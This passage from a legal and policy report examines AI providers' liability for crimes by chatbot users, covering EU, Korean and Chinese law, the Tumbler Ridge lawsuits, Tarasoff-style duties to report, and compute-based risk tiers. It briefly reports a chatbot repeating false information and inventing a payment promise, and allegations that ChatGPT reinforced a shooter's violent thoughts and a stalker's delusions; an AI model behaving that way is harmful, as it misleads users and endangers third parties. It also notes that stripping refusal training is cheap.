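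Lawyers had long disagreed about whether software was a product under the old rules. Article 4 of the new directive settles this by including software in its definition of a product. According to the recitals, this applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

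Information, however, is not a product. The recitals give the contents of e-books and media files as examples. The Court of Justice had reached a similar result in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a painful reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

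OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's answers are information in the same sense. A plaintiff could reply that the newspaper merely carried the advice, while a chatbot's software produces its answers. The directive doesn't resolve this, so European courts may separate an app's design from its words, much as Conway did.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning. The recitals extend foreseeable use to misuse only if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration or children behaving as children predictably do. Poisoning somebody is plainly unreasonable, so a victim would do better to argue that the public is entitled to expect safeguards against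 obvious criminal requests.

The rules on evidence help plaintiffs considerably:

- Under Article 9, once a plaintiff has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use.
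- If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a plaintiff who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely gets the benefit of a presumption on that point.

The company can rebut all of these presumptions. They would help most with questions about how a model works, such as why a filter missed a conversation. They are less useful for showing that a poisoner would have stopped if the chatbot had refused to answer, because the difficulty of proving this does not come from technical complexity.

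Under Article 13, which deals with crimes more directly, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because another person's act also contributed to the harm. The recitals give the example of a hacker exploiting a product's cybersecurity weakness, so the legislators clearly expected manufacturers to compensate victims of some deliberate crimes. But the victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect contributed to the harm. A cybersecurity weakness like the one in the example is an obvious defect, but an accurate answer to a question about medicines may not be.

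The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A victim does not need to have bought or used the product.

Each member state still sets its own negligence law. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have required disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A family suing a provider for carelessness must therefore rely on national rules, which differ in how hard they make it to prove fault and causation.

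### South Korea's limit to movable goods

South Korea's Product Liability Act applies only to manufactured or processed movables. The Civil Act defines things as physical objects, electricity and other natural forces that people can control, and on the usual view software by itself is none of these. Software built into a car or a medical device can make that product defective. ChatGPT runs on remote servers and does not make the user's phone defective, so the Product Liability Act probably does not apply to it.

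This leaves the ordinary rules on civil wrongs. Under Article 750 of the Civil Act, anyone who intentionally or negligently harms another person by an unlawful act must compensate them. Article 760(3) treats people who incite or help a wrongdoer as joint wrongdoers, so each is liable to the victim for the whole loss.

Korean courts accept that a person can aid a civil wrong through carelessness, although aiding a crime requires intent. The careless help must have an adequate causal link to the harm, which depends partly on what the helper could foresee. The Supreme Court has applied this rule to people who gave fraudsters access to their bank accounts. It considered whether they could have foreseen that kind of fraud, and did not hold all of them liable.

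The families of Kim So-young's victims could therefore sue OpenAI under either article without proving that anyone there knew about her. They would have to show that a reasonable provider would have connected her questions about fatal doses with her remark about having committed many crimes, and that acting on them would probably have saved the men. The second point would be difficult to prove because she already had the medicine.

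Korea's AI Basic Act could influence such suits even though it mainly sets regulatory duties. Yu Chang-ha, a lawyer at the firm LIN, told a seminar in November that companies should worry less about the act's fine of 30 million won (about $22,000) than about damages (Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *AI Accidents Could Spread into Class Actions*). Korea now allows class actions only over securities, but the National Assembly is discussing whether to extend them. Yu expects courts to look closely at whether a company did its best to comply, appointed people to be responsible and documented its checks. A provider's records would therefore help its defence if it had been careful and could hurt it if not. Yu was talking mainly about AI in the sensitive uses that the act calls high-impact, which may not include a general chatbot.

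Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, said at another seminar that the act does not adequately address compensation or how to divide liability between a model's developer and the company that operates it (Kim Dong-won (2026), in *What Counts as High-Impact AI?*). A model might be sound when the developer supplies it but become faulty after later training or an update. Jeong wants companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident, and favours assessing the effects of new rules before adding them.

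### The Hangzhou ruling on a false answer

The Hangzhou Internet Court has given the clearest ruling outside the United States on a chatbot company's duty of care. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he corrected it, the chatbot repeated the false information and generated an offer to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. The chatbot retracted its answer after he gave it the university's official information, and he sued the company for 9,999 yuan. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that the court had rejected his claim and that neither side had appealed.

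The court held that the offer of money did not bind the company, because an AI model has no legal personality and the company had not authorised it to make promises. It then classed the chatbot as a service, so the company could be liable only if it was at fault under Article 1165 of China's Civil Code. The Code makes producers liable for defective products even when they are not at fault.

The judges gave several reasons for requiring fault. A chatbot has no single defined purpose, and there is no workable quality standard for testing its answers in advance. The answers usually pose no great danger, and the provider cannot fully foresee or control them. Strict liability might also discourage innovation.

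The standard of care has three levels. A provider must strictly review content that the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong. For general accuracy, it need only take measures usual in the industry. The company had met this standard by displaying warnings and using retrieval, a technique in which the model looks up documents before answering. Liang had also failed to prove that the false answer caused him actual loss.

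These reasons apply only partly to violent crime. The provider still cannot fully control its model's answers, but the assumption that answers are usually harmless is much weaker for a request about poisoning. The harm is also more serious, since Liang claimed a financial loss and a poisoning victim has lost their health or life. A Chinese court could require more care in such a case without abandoning the fault standard. The provider could still cite Article 1175 of the Civil Code, which makes a third party who causes harm liable for it, and argue that only the poisoner should pay.

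## Duties to warn or to report a dangerous user

A duty to report requires a provider to tell the police or another authority that a user may hurt someone, while a duty to warn requires it to tell the potential victim. A provider that stays silent about the user can breach either duty even if its model refused every dangerous request.

Two other kinds of disclosure are easy to confuse with these duties. Police who already suspect someone can use a warrant or similar order to demand that person's chats, and the provider then only has to respond. A provider may also have to report a serious incident involving its model to a regulator, as the EU's AI Act requires for the most capable models, but that report is about the model and doesn't have to name a user. The largest group of lawsuits against OpenAI over a single crime rests on the claim that it should have gone to the police on its own initiative.

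### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and a staff member, wounded about two dozen others and killed herself.

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT eight months before the shooting. In June 2025 its automated systems flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that employees discussed whether to alert the police and that the company decided against it. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the chats did not meet its threshold of an immediate risk of severe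 physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar later opened a second account, which OpenAI says it learned of only after the shooting.

The two sides disagree about who decided not to tell the police. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that Lehane was not involved and that public relations played no part. If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI's own experts foresaw the danger, and its decision not to report would be much harder to defend than an honest misjudgement.

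OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. Days later, seven families sued him and the company in federal court in San Francisco. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they also called ChatGPT a defective product, built to reinforce violent thoughts instead of challenging them. Thirty more people who had been at the school sued on 2 September. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reports that British Columbia announced its own suit on 21 September, and that its attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chats.

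OpenAI changed its referral policy within weeks of the shooting. In a letter to the Canadian government in late February, it said it had made its criteria more flexible because a user who poses an imminent risk might not mention a target, method or time. It added that it would have reported the June 2025 account under the new criteria. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI also promised to get better at detecting repeat offenders.

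The plaintiffs generally cannot use the new policy to prove that the old one was careless. American federal courts do not admit evidence of later safety improvements to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them.

### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians asked the campus police to detain him, but the police found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

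The California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a potential victim once they determine, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Under California's current statute, a therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that only permit therapists to disclose a threat, and four that do neither.

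Lior favours a narrow version of this duty for AI companies. Like Poddar's therapist, OpenAI learned in private that somebody might be dangerous, and the people at risk had no way of finding out. Lior considers Tumbler Ridge a relatively straightforward case because software flagged the chats and people then read them.

But Tarasoff is an awkward precedent for the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. Poddar's clinicians did call the police, who released him. The clinicians failed by not warning the victim.

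### Relationship, victim and control

The Tarasoff duty depends on a special relationship. A therapist has one with a patient because the therapist agrees to treat the patient and is trained to assess danger. OpenAI does not agree to treat anyone. Many users confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist, but their relationship is with a product, and OpenAI's staff see almost none of the conversations.

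Lior argues that the duty might be easier to impose on AI companies than on therapists, since AI companies owe their users less confidentiality. This removes an objection to the duty, but it does not create the relationship the duty depends on. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Dyroff* also helps OpenAI. In that case, a man bought heroin from someone he met on a discussion site. Besides granting the site immunity, the court held that the site owed him no duty of care because its neutral features had not created the risk.

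The plaintiffs have a better argument about June 2025, when OpenAI's investigators apparently assessed Van Rootselaar much as a clinician would. They can also avoid having to show a special relationship by arguing that ChatGPT made her more dangerous, since a company that increases a risk can owe a duty of care without one. The mother in *Garcia* established a duty under Florida law in roughly this way.

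Poddar's therapist could work out whom he meant to kill, and California's courts have taken seriously the requirement that a victim be identifiable. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender in custody had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released. The county released him without warning anyone, and he killed a boy within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had threatened no identifiable child.

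No published account suggests that Van Rootselaar named a victim in the chats OpenAI reviewed in 2025. *Thompson* favours OpenAI on this point, although the plaintiffs can answer that a call to the police does not require a victim's name. The police need to know who the suspect is, and OpenAI could have helped them find out.

A suit by a woman using the name Jane Doe fits Tarasoff better. She says ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her, and OpenAI failed to warn the people named in his chats. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her allegation that OpenAI had once deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. In her complaint, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), she describes the resulting danger as one to "identifiable individuals".

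A provider differs from a therapist most in how much control it has over a dangerous person. A therapist can keep seeing a patient, adjust the treatment or try to have the patient committed. OpenAI fully controls what ChatGPT sends to a user, but outside the chat it can do little more than close the account and alert someone. Closing the account may even make things worse, because the company can no longer monitor a person it has just judged dangerous.

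The plaintiffs must also show that a report would have prevented the shooting. The RCMP has said that officers had already visited the family's home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. A report from OpenAI might have led the police to look again, or it might only have added to a file that already contained similar warnings. Any effect would have had to last the eight months until the shooting.

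### OpenAI's motion to dismiss

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, and a less redacted version of its motion became public on 7 December. The company argues that no law required it to report Van Rootselaar's chats, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss School Shooting Suits, Saying It Had No Duty to Alert Police* (2026). It also denies having a psychotherapist's special duty, which it says arises when a patient clearly threatens a specific person.

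OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs claim that an update in autumn 2025 made violent material easier for her to get. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version, said she would switch to another AI tool and then cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90%.

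These figures help OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, particularly if she had mostly stopped using it months earlier. They help less against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because 1,800 refused requests gave the company a lot of warning. A plaintiff could argue that somebody should have noticed the pattern on the second account.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the cases, had not ruled on the motion by early December. She must also consider OpenAI's argument that the suits belong in Canada, where Tarasoff would not be binding. On 3 December she rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chats secret, except for parts such as advice on weapons. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. Corley said a central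 issue was how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental-health problems, which suggests that the cases will not depend only on the decision not to call the police.

OpenAI has also denied a duty to warn in the Florida State University litigation, as Law360 reports. Its argument may be stronger there, because nobody has shown that its staff reviewed that gunman's chats before the attack.

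### What the statutes require

The United States requires online services to report one group of crimes, those involving the sexual exploitation of children. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, a provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and enticement. A large service that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. If such a crime is planned or imminent, the provider may report it but does not have to. Under the statute, services need not monitor users or search for such material.

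No comparable federal duty covers murder. The Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of users' messages, but it lets a service give them to a government body if the service believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. The Act's definition of a government body includes only American ones, so this exception may not have allowed OpenAI to send the chats directly to the RCMP.

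That problem disappears if the Act does not apply to ChatGPT, and Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that it does. But Section 2258A takes its definition of a provider from the same body of law, so a chatbot that the Stored Communications Act does not cover might also have no duty to report child abuse.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act is much broader. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is under way or is likely to happen. It must pass on all the relevant information it has. If it cannot tell which member state is concerned, it can inform Europol, the EU's police agency, or the authorities where it is established or has its legal representative.

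This threshold is lower than the one OpenAI applied in 2025. Article 18 requires only a suspicion that a crime is likely, and the danger need not be immediate. A provider could be in breach if its staff read chats like Van Rootselaar's from a user in France and waited for evidence of an immediate risk before reporting them.

Article 18 applies to chatbots only if their providers count as hosts. There is a fairly good case that they host users' prompts and files, since hosting does not require making anything public. OpenAI could reply that it keeps this material only to generate answers. No court appears to have decided the point, and the Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine does not settle it. Article 18 also applies only if the provider is "aware" of the information, and it is unclear whether an automated flag that no employee has read is enough. According to the Act's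 recitals, Article 18 gives services no legal basis for profiling users to find possible criminals.

National law can also impose a duty to report. Section 138 of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who receives credible information about a planned murder in time to prevent it and tells neither the authorities nor the intended victim. It applies to individuals, so in a German case the employee who read the chat could be liable.

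Article 14 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI covers the widest range of conduct. A provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activities with its service must act against the user, for example by issuing a warning, restricting functions or suspending the service. It must also keep the relevant records and report to the competent department. The Chinese term for illegal activities includes minor administrative offences and nonviolent conduct, so the duty can extend to prohibited political speech. The article does not define discovery or set a deadline.

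South Korea has no general duty to warn about or report a dangerous user. Its Criminal Procedure Act lets anyone report a crime but obliges only public officials to do so, and the main exception for private persons concerns certain national security offences. Data protection law lets a company share personal information if this is clearly necessary to protect someone's life from an urgent danger. The National Assembly does not appear to have passed a bill turning this permission into a duty for AI providers.

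| Rule | What triggers a report | Crimes covered |
|---|---|---|
| United States, section 2258A | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | Child sexual abuse material, child sex trafficking and enticement |
| European Union, Article 18 | Awareness of information that gives rise to a suspicion | Crimes that threaten life or safety |
| China, Article 14 | Discovery of a user's illegal activity | Any illegal activity that uses the service |
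| South Korea | No general duty to report | Mainly certain national security offences |

In December, after one of her victims had gone to hospital, Kim So-young wrote about having committed many crimes. Korean law would not have required a report even if an OpenAI employee had read the remark. Article 18 probably would have, if the events had taken place in the EU and OpenAI counted as a host. There is no public evidence that anyone read the remark, so even the European duty might not have arisen.

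### False alarms, privacy and people who need help

Very few users are planning a murder, so even an accurate detector would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose one user in a million is planning a murder, and a detector catches 90% of these users but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Among 100 million users, it would correctly flag 90 people and wrongly flag about 100,000. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of the false alarms and missed none of the real ones, the company would still report about 1,000 innocent people to the police.

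These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would create a similar problem. Lior notes that even trained psychotherapists find violence hard to predict, and that violent language is common online. A mistaken report can also be dangerous if armed officers visit someone in a mental-health crisis. The threat of liability would push companies to report too much, unless the law also penalised careless reports.

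More reporting also requires more people to read private chats. Two ChatGPT users have brought a proposed class action claiming that outside contractors review millions of conversations and that OpenAI misled them about this (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). A company could therefore face lawsuits both for reading chats and for failing to act on them. In the United States, a law that compelled companies to search chats for the police could violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government. This is one reason it matters that section 2258A does not require companies to search.

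If users expected to be reported to the police, some might stop confiding in chatbots and miss a suggestion to call a helpline. Therapists made the same objection to Tarasoff. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. In an NPR story, the law professor Eric Goldman worried that strict rules could make chatbots less useful to people who need them, and said that the cause of an atrocity is often unclear.

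A duty that depends on knowledge also gives companies a reason not to look for threats. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate blindness, but a company can employ too few reviewers. Lior cites *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the son killed himself, and that Google never restricted the account. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told Bond that companies should not be left to regulate themselves, and he favours mandatory reporting of violent threats. A statute could at least specify how serious a threat must be and who should review it. Otherwise, a jury would decide both questions after a death.

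Published figures give little idea of how often providers report violent users. Financial News took its numbers from OpenAI's transparency reports, which count police requests for chat data:

| Period | Requests | Requests after which OpenAI shared data |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 8 | 6 |
| Second half of 2024 | 13 | 10 |
| First half of 2025 | 26 | 23 |

OpenAI had received no such requests in 2023. It does not appear to have published how many users it refers to the police over threats of violence, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of its referrals were justified. It does publish the number of reports it makes of child sexual exploitation, which rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Those figures are a poor guide to how many reports a duty to report violence would produce, because software can recognise many abuse images by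 comparing them with known files, while a plan to kill someone has to be inferred from what the user writes.

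## Risk tiers and what triggers them

A risk tier is a legal class of AI models or systems to which a set of duties attaches. A duty to warn depends on what a provider's staff know about one user. A tier applies whoever the users are, usually before anyone has misused the model, because of some feature of the model, its use or its provider. Legislators have used four kinds of trigger:

- Training compute is the total number of arithmetical operations that a developer spends on training a model.
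- Capability is what the model can do, which developers measure with tests.
- Field of use is the activity in which somebody uses the model, such as hiring or medicine.
- Public reach is how many people use a service, or how strongly it could influence them.

A developer can estimate compute before training starts and test capability before release, but it learns what fields the model is used in and how widely only once it has customers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and reports that prohibitions concern what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

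### The EU's two tiers for general-purpose models

The lower tier of the EU's AI Act covers all general-purpose models on the EU market. The Act's definition of these models sets no numerical threshold, and critics found it vague, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took at least 10^23 operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, is not covered even if its training reached that threshold.

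The upper tier is for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". One of the two ways a model can enter it is by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider can try to show that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk.

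The Commission can also designate a model for the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of other models in that tier. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. Designation lets the Commission include an unusually efficient model that falls below the 10^25 compute threshold.

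The European Commission explained in its questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies then made. The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces.

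The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses depend on the field of use and cover systems for purposes such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and marking exams. The size of the underlying model does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so a hiring tool is high-risk even if it runs on a tiny model.

### South Korea's three categories

Korea's AI Basic Act also has a compute threshold, but it is ten times higher than the EU's. A system counts as high-performance AI if its training took at least 10^26 operations and it meets two further conditions in the enforcement decree. It must use the most advanced technology, and its risks must be serious enough to threaten people's lives, safety or basic rights on a broad scale. The ministry chose 10^26 partly because American rules use the same number.

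*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that in January the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met these criteria. At the time, outside researchers estimated that xAI's Grok 4 had used more than 10^26 operations. If they were right, Grok 4 must have failed one of the further conditions. The ministry gave its January view before the stronger models of 2026 came out. It revised the decree in July, but the changes listed in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) concern matters such as public procurement and support for startups.

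An AI system is high-impact if it is used in a field that the act lists, such as energy, health care, hiring or lending, and the risk is large enough. The government said in January that no Korean service was yet in this category, although highly automated cars could be later.

Kang Ji-won, a lawyer whom Kim Dong-won quotes, said in November that companies struggle to tell whether they are covered. Lending is on the list, but it is unclear whether setting insurance premiums or automated share trading counts too. Kang also pointed out that the act regulates companies that "provide" AI. A bank that builds its own system to assess loan applications could claim it provides loans and only uses the AI internally.

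The third category, generative AI, covers systems that produce text, images, sound or video. Their providers mainly have to tell people when they are dealing with AI or its output. The categories can overlap. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system that is both high-performance and high-impact would have to meet both sets of requirements.

### Compute and revenue in California and New York

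California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, sorts developers into two tiers by training compute and revenue. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a "frontier model", which is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. According to a California State Assembly analysis, frontier developers must publish a high-level transparency report, and large ones must also publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks.

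New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 identified large developers by their spending on computing power. As amended in 2026, the act uses the same compute and revenue tests as California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind.

Revenue measures what a company can afford, not how dangerous its model is. A revenue threshold spares a university or a startup the cost of a compliance department. But it also gives a poor company with a very powerful model lighter duties than a rich one, even though the poor company may have less money for safeguards.

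### China's test of public influence

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which have no compute threshold, require services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities (Article 17). Under rules from 2018, that phrase covers forums, chat groups, live streams and similar services, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could mobilise people to act.

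A chatbot that talks to one person at a time doesn't obviously fit that description, but in practice regulators expect most chatbots open to the public to go through the procedure. The Measures do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore cover a small model in a popular app but not a far more capable one that a company uses only in its own laboratory. This scope makes sense if the main worry is what citizens read and say to each other, but it is poorly suited to finding models that can help build weapons.

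### A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

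Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^25 operations, at roughly six operations per parameter per token.

| Tier | Trigger | Does the model enter it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | About 10^23 operations and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video | Yes |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | Yes, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
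| South Korea, high-performance AI | At least 10^26 operations and two further conditions | No |
| South Korea, generative AI | Producing text, images, sound or video | Yes |
| California and New York, frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | No |
| China, public opinion or mobilisation | A public service with the capacity to influence people | Probably, if the company offers it to the public there |
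| EU high-risk and Korean high-impact AI | Use in a listed field | Only in products for those fields |

The same model is therefore in the EU's highest tier for general-purpose models but is not a frontier model in California, regardless of its developer's revenue.

Developers keep training a model after this first stage, for example with reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and learns from a score. A recital of the EU AI Act counts the computation used for everything meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, and New York's amended act largely follows it. The Korean act refers to "cumulative" computation, which suggests that later training counts, but it does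 not list the stages.

If the company in the example used another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would be 7 × 10^25 and none of the answers in the table would change. The rule of thumb is less reliable for reinforcement learning because the model generates many attempts for each one it learns from, and generating them also takes computation. None of these laws counts the computation a model uses to answer customers, although letting a model reason for longer often makes it more capable.

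Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that would be about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Undoing a model's training to refuse dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of this, so the modification that matters most for misuse would not make anyone a provider under this test. SB 53 also excludes such companies, because a frontier developer must itself have used the required computing power.

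### Whether compute still tracks danger

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that call the American and Korean thresholds into question. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that many took far fewer (reported in Jiqizhixin, *Anthropic Makes a Rare Disclosure of Its Loss Curves*, 2026). He also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning (reported in backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026), so it can be compared directly with California's threshold.

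So a model can be among the best in the world without being a frontier model in California or high-performance AI in South Korea. SB 53 can still cover Anthropic, because a single model above the compute threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might well have used more than 10^26 operations in training.

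Better algorithms explain much of the change. Liberty Times' *AI Can Get Stronger without Piling Up Chips* (2026) summarises McCandlish's view that they let a developer build a more capable model with the same amount of computation or less. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 have made training about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now match a model that previously took 3 × 10^26 operations by using 10^26, which is California's threshold.

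Earlier signs of this came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a third of the EU's threshold. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks.

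Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's abilities at much lower cost. The EU counts the computation used to generate those answers, but it is less clear whether the EU also counts the computation used to train the large model.

The dispute has reached Congress. In October, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a draft federal safety bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations. He attributed the draft to Anthropic and said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he later put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

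Kaplan's figures came out four days after those remarks, and they weaken the comparison. If several leading models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a threshold of 10^25 is much closer to the frontier than Sacks assumed. But he may still be right that the threshold would reach startups, because computing power gets cheaper and a fixed threshold therefore covers more companies every year.

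The case for using compute as a trigger is mainly practical. A developer can calculate compute before building a model, and so know in advance which duties will apply, but it can test capabilities only after the model exists. With the same methods and data, more compute usually produces a more capable model, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Compute is harder for outsiders to measure. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude had typically been too high, so a regulator would need the developer's records.

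The alternatives have problems too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Direct tests of dangerous abilities come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but they can miss abilities that users later discover. ITIF, a Washington think tank, calls Korea's compute threshold blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) and prefers oversight based on how systems perform.

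Updating the compute threshold would help only if legislators agreed on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models should rise as developers use more compute, while one meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger should fall as algorithms improve. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities follows the first approach, because it compares models with the most advanced ones. A model could therefore stop qualifying when better ones appear, even though it would still be just as useful to a criminal.

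California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and can recommend changes to the legislature. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, treats which companies the law should cover as one of the choices still to be made.

Compute is defensible as a first filter if a regulator can exempt models it wrongly captures and add those it wrongly misses. The EU can do both, at least on paper, because providers can contest the presumption that applies above the threshold and the Commission can designate models below it. California has no equivalent power to add an efficient model that falls below its threshold, and Korea's further conditions can only remove models that have already passed 10^26.

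### Ordinary crime and tiers for catastrophe

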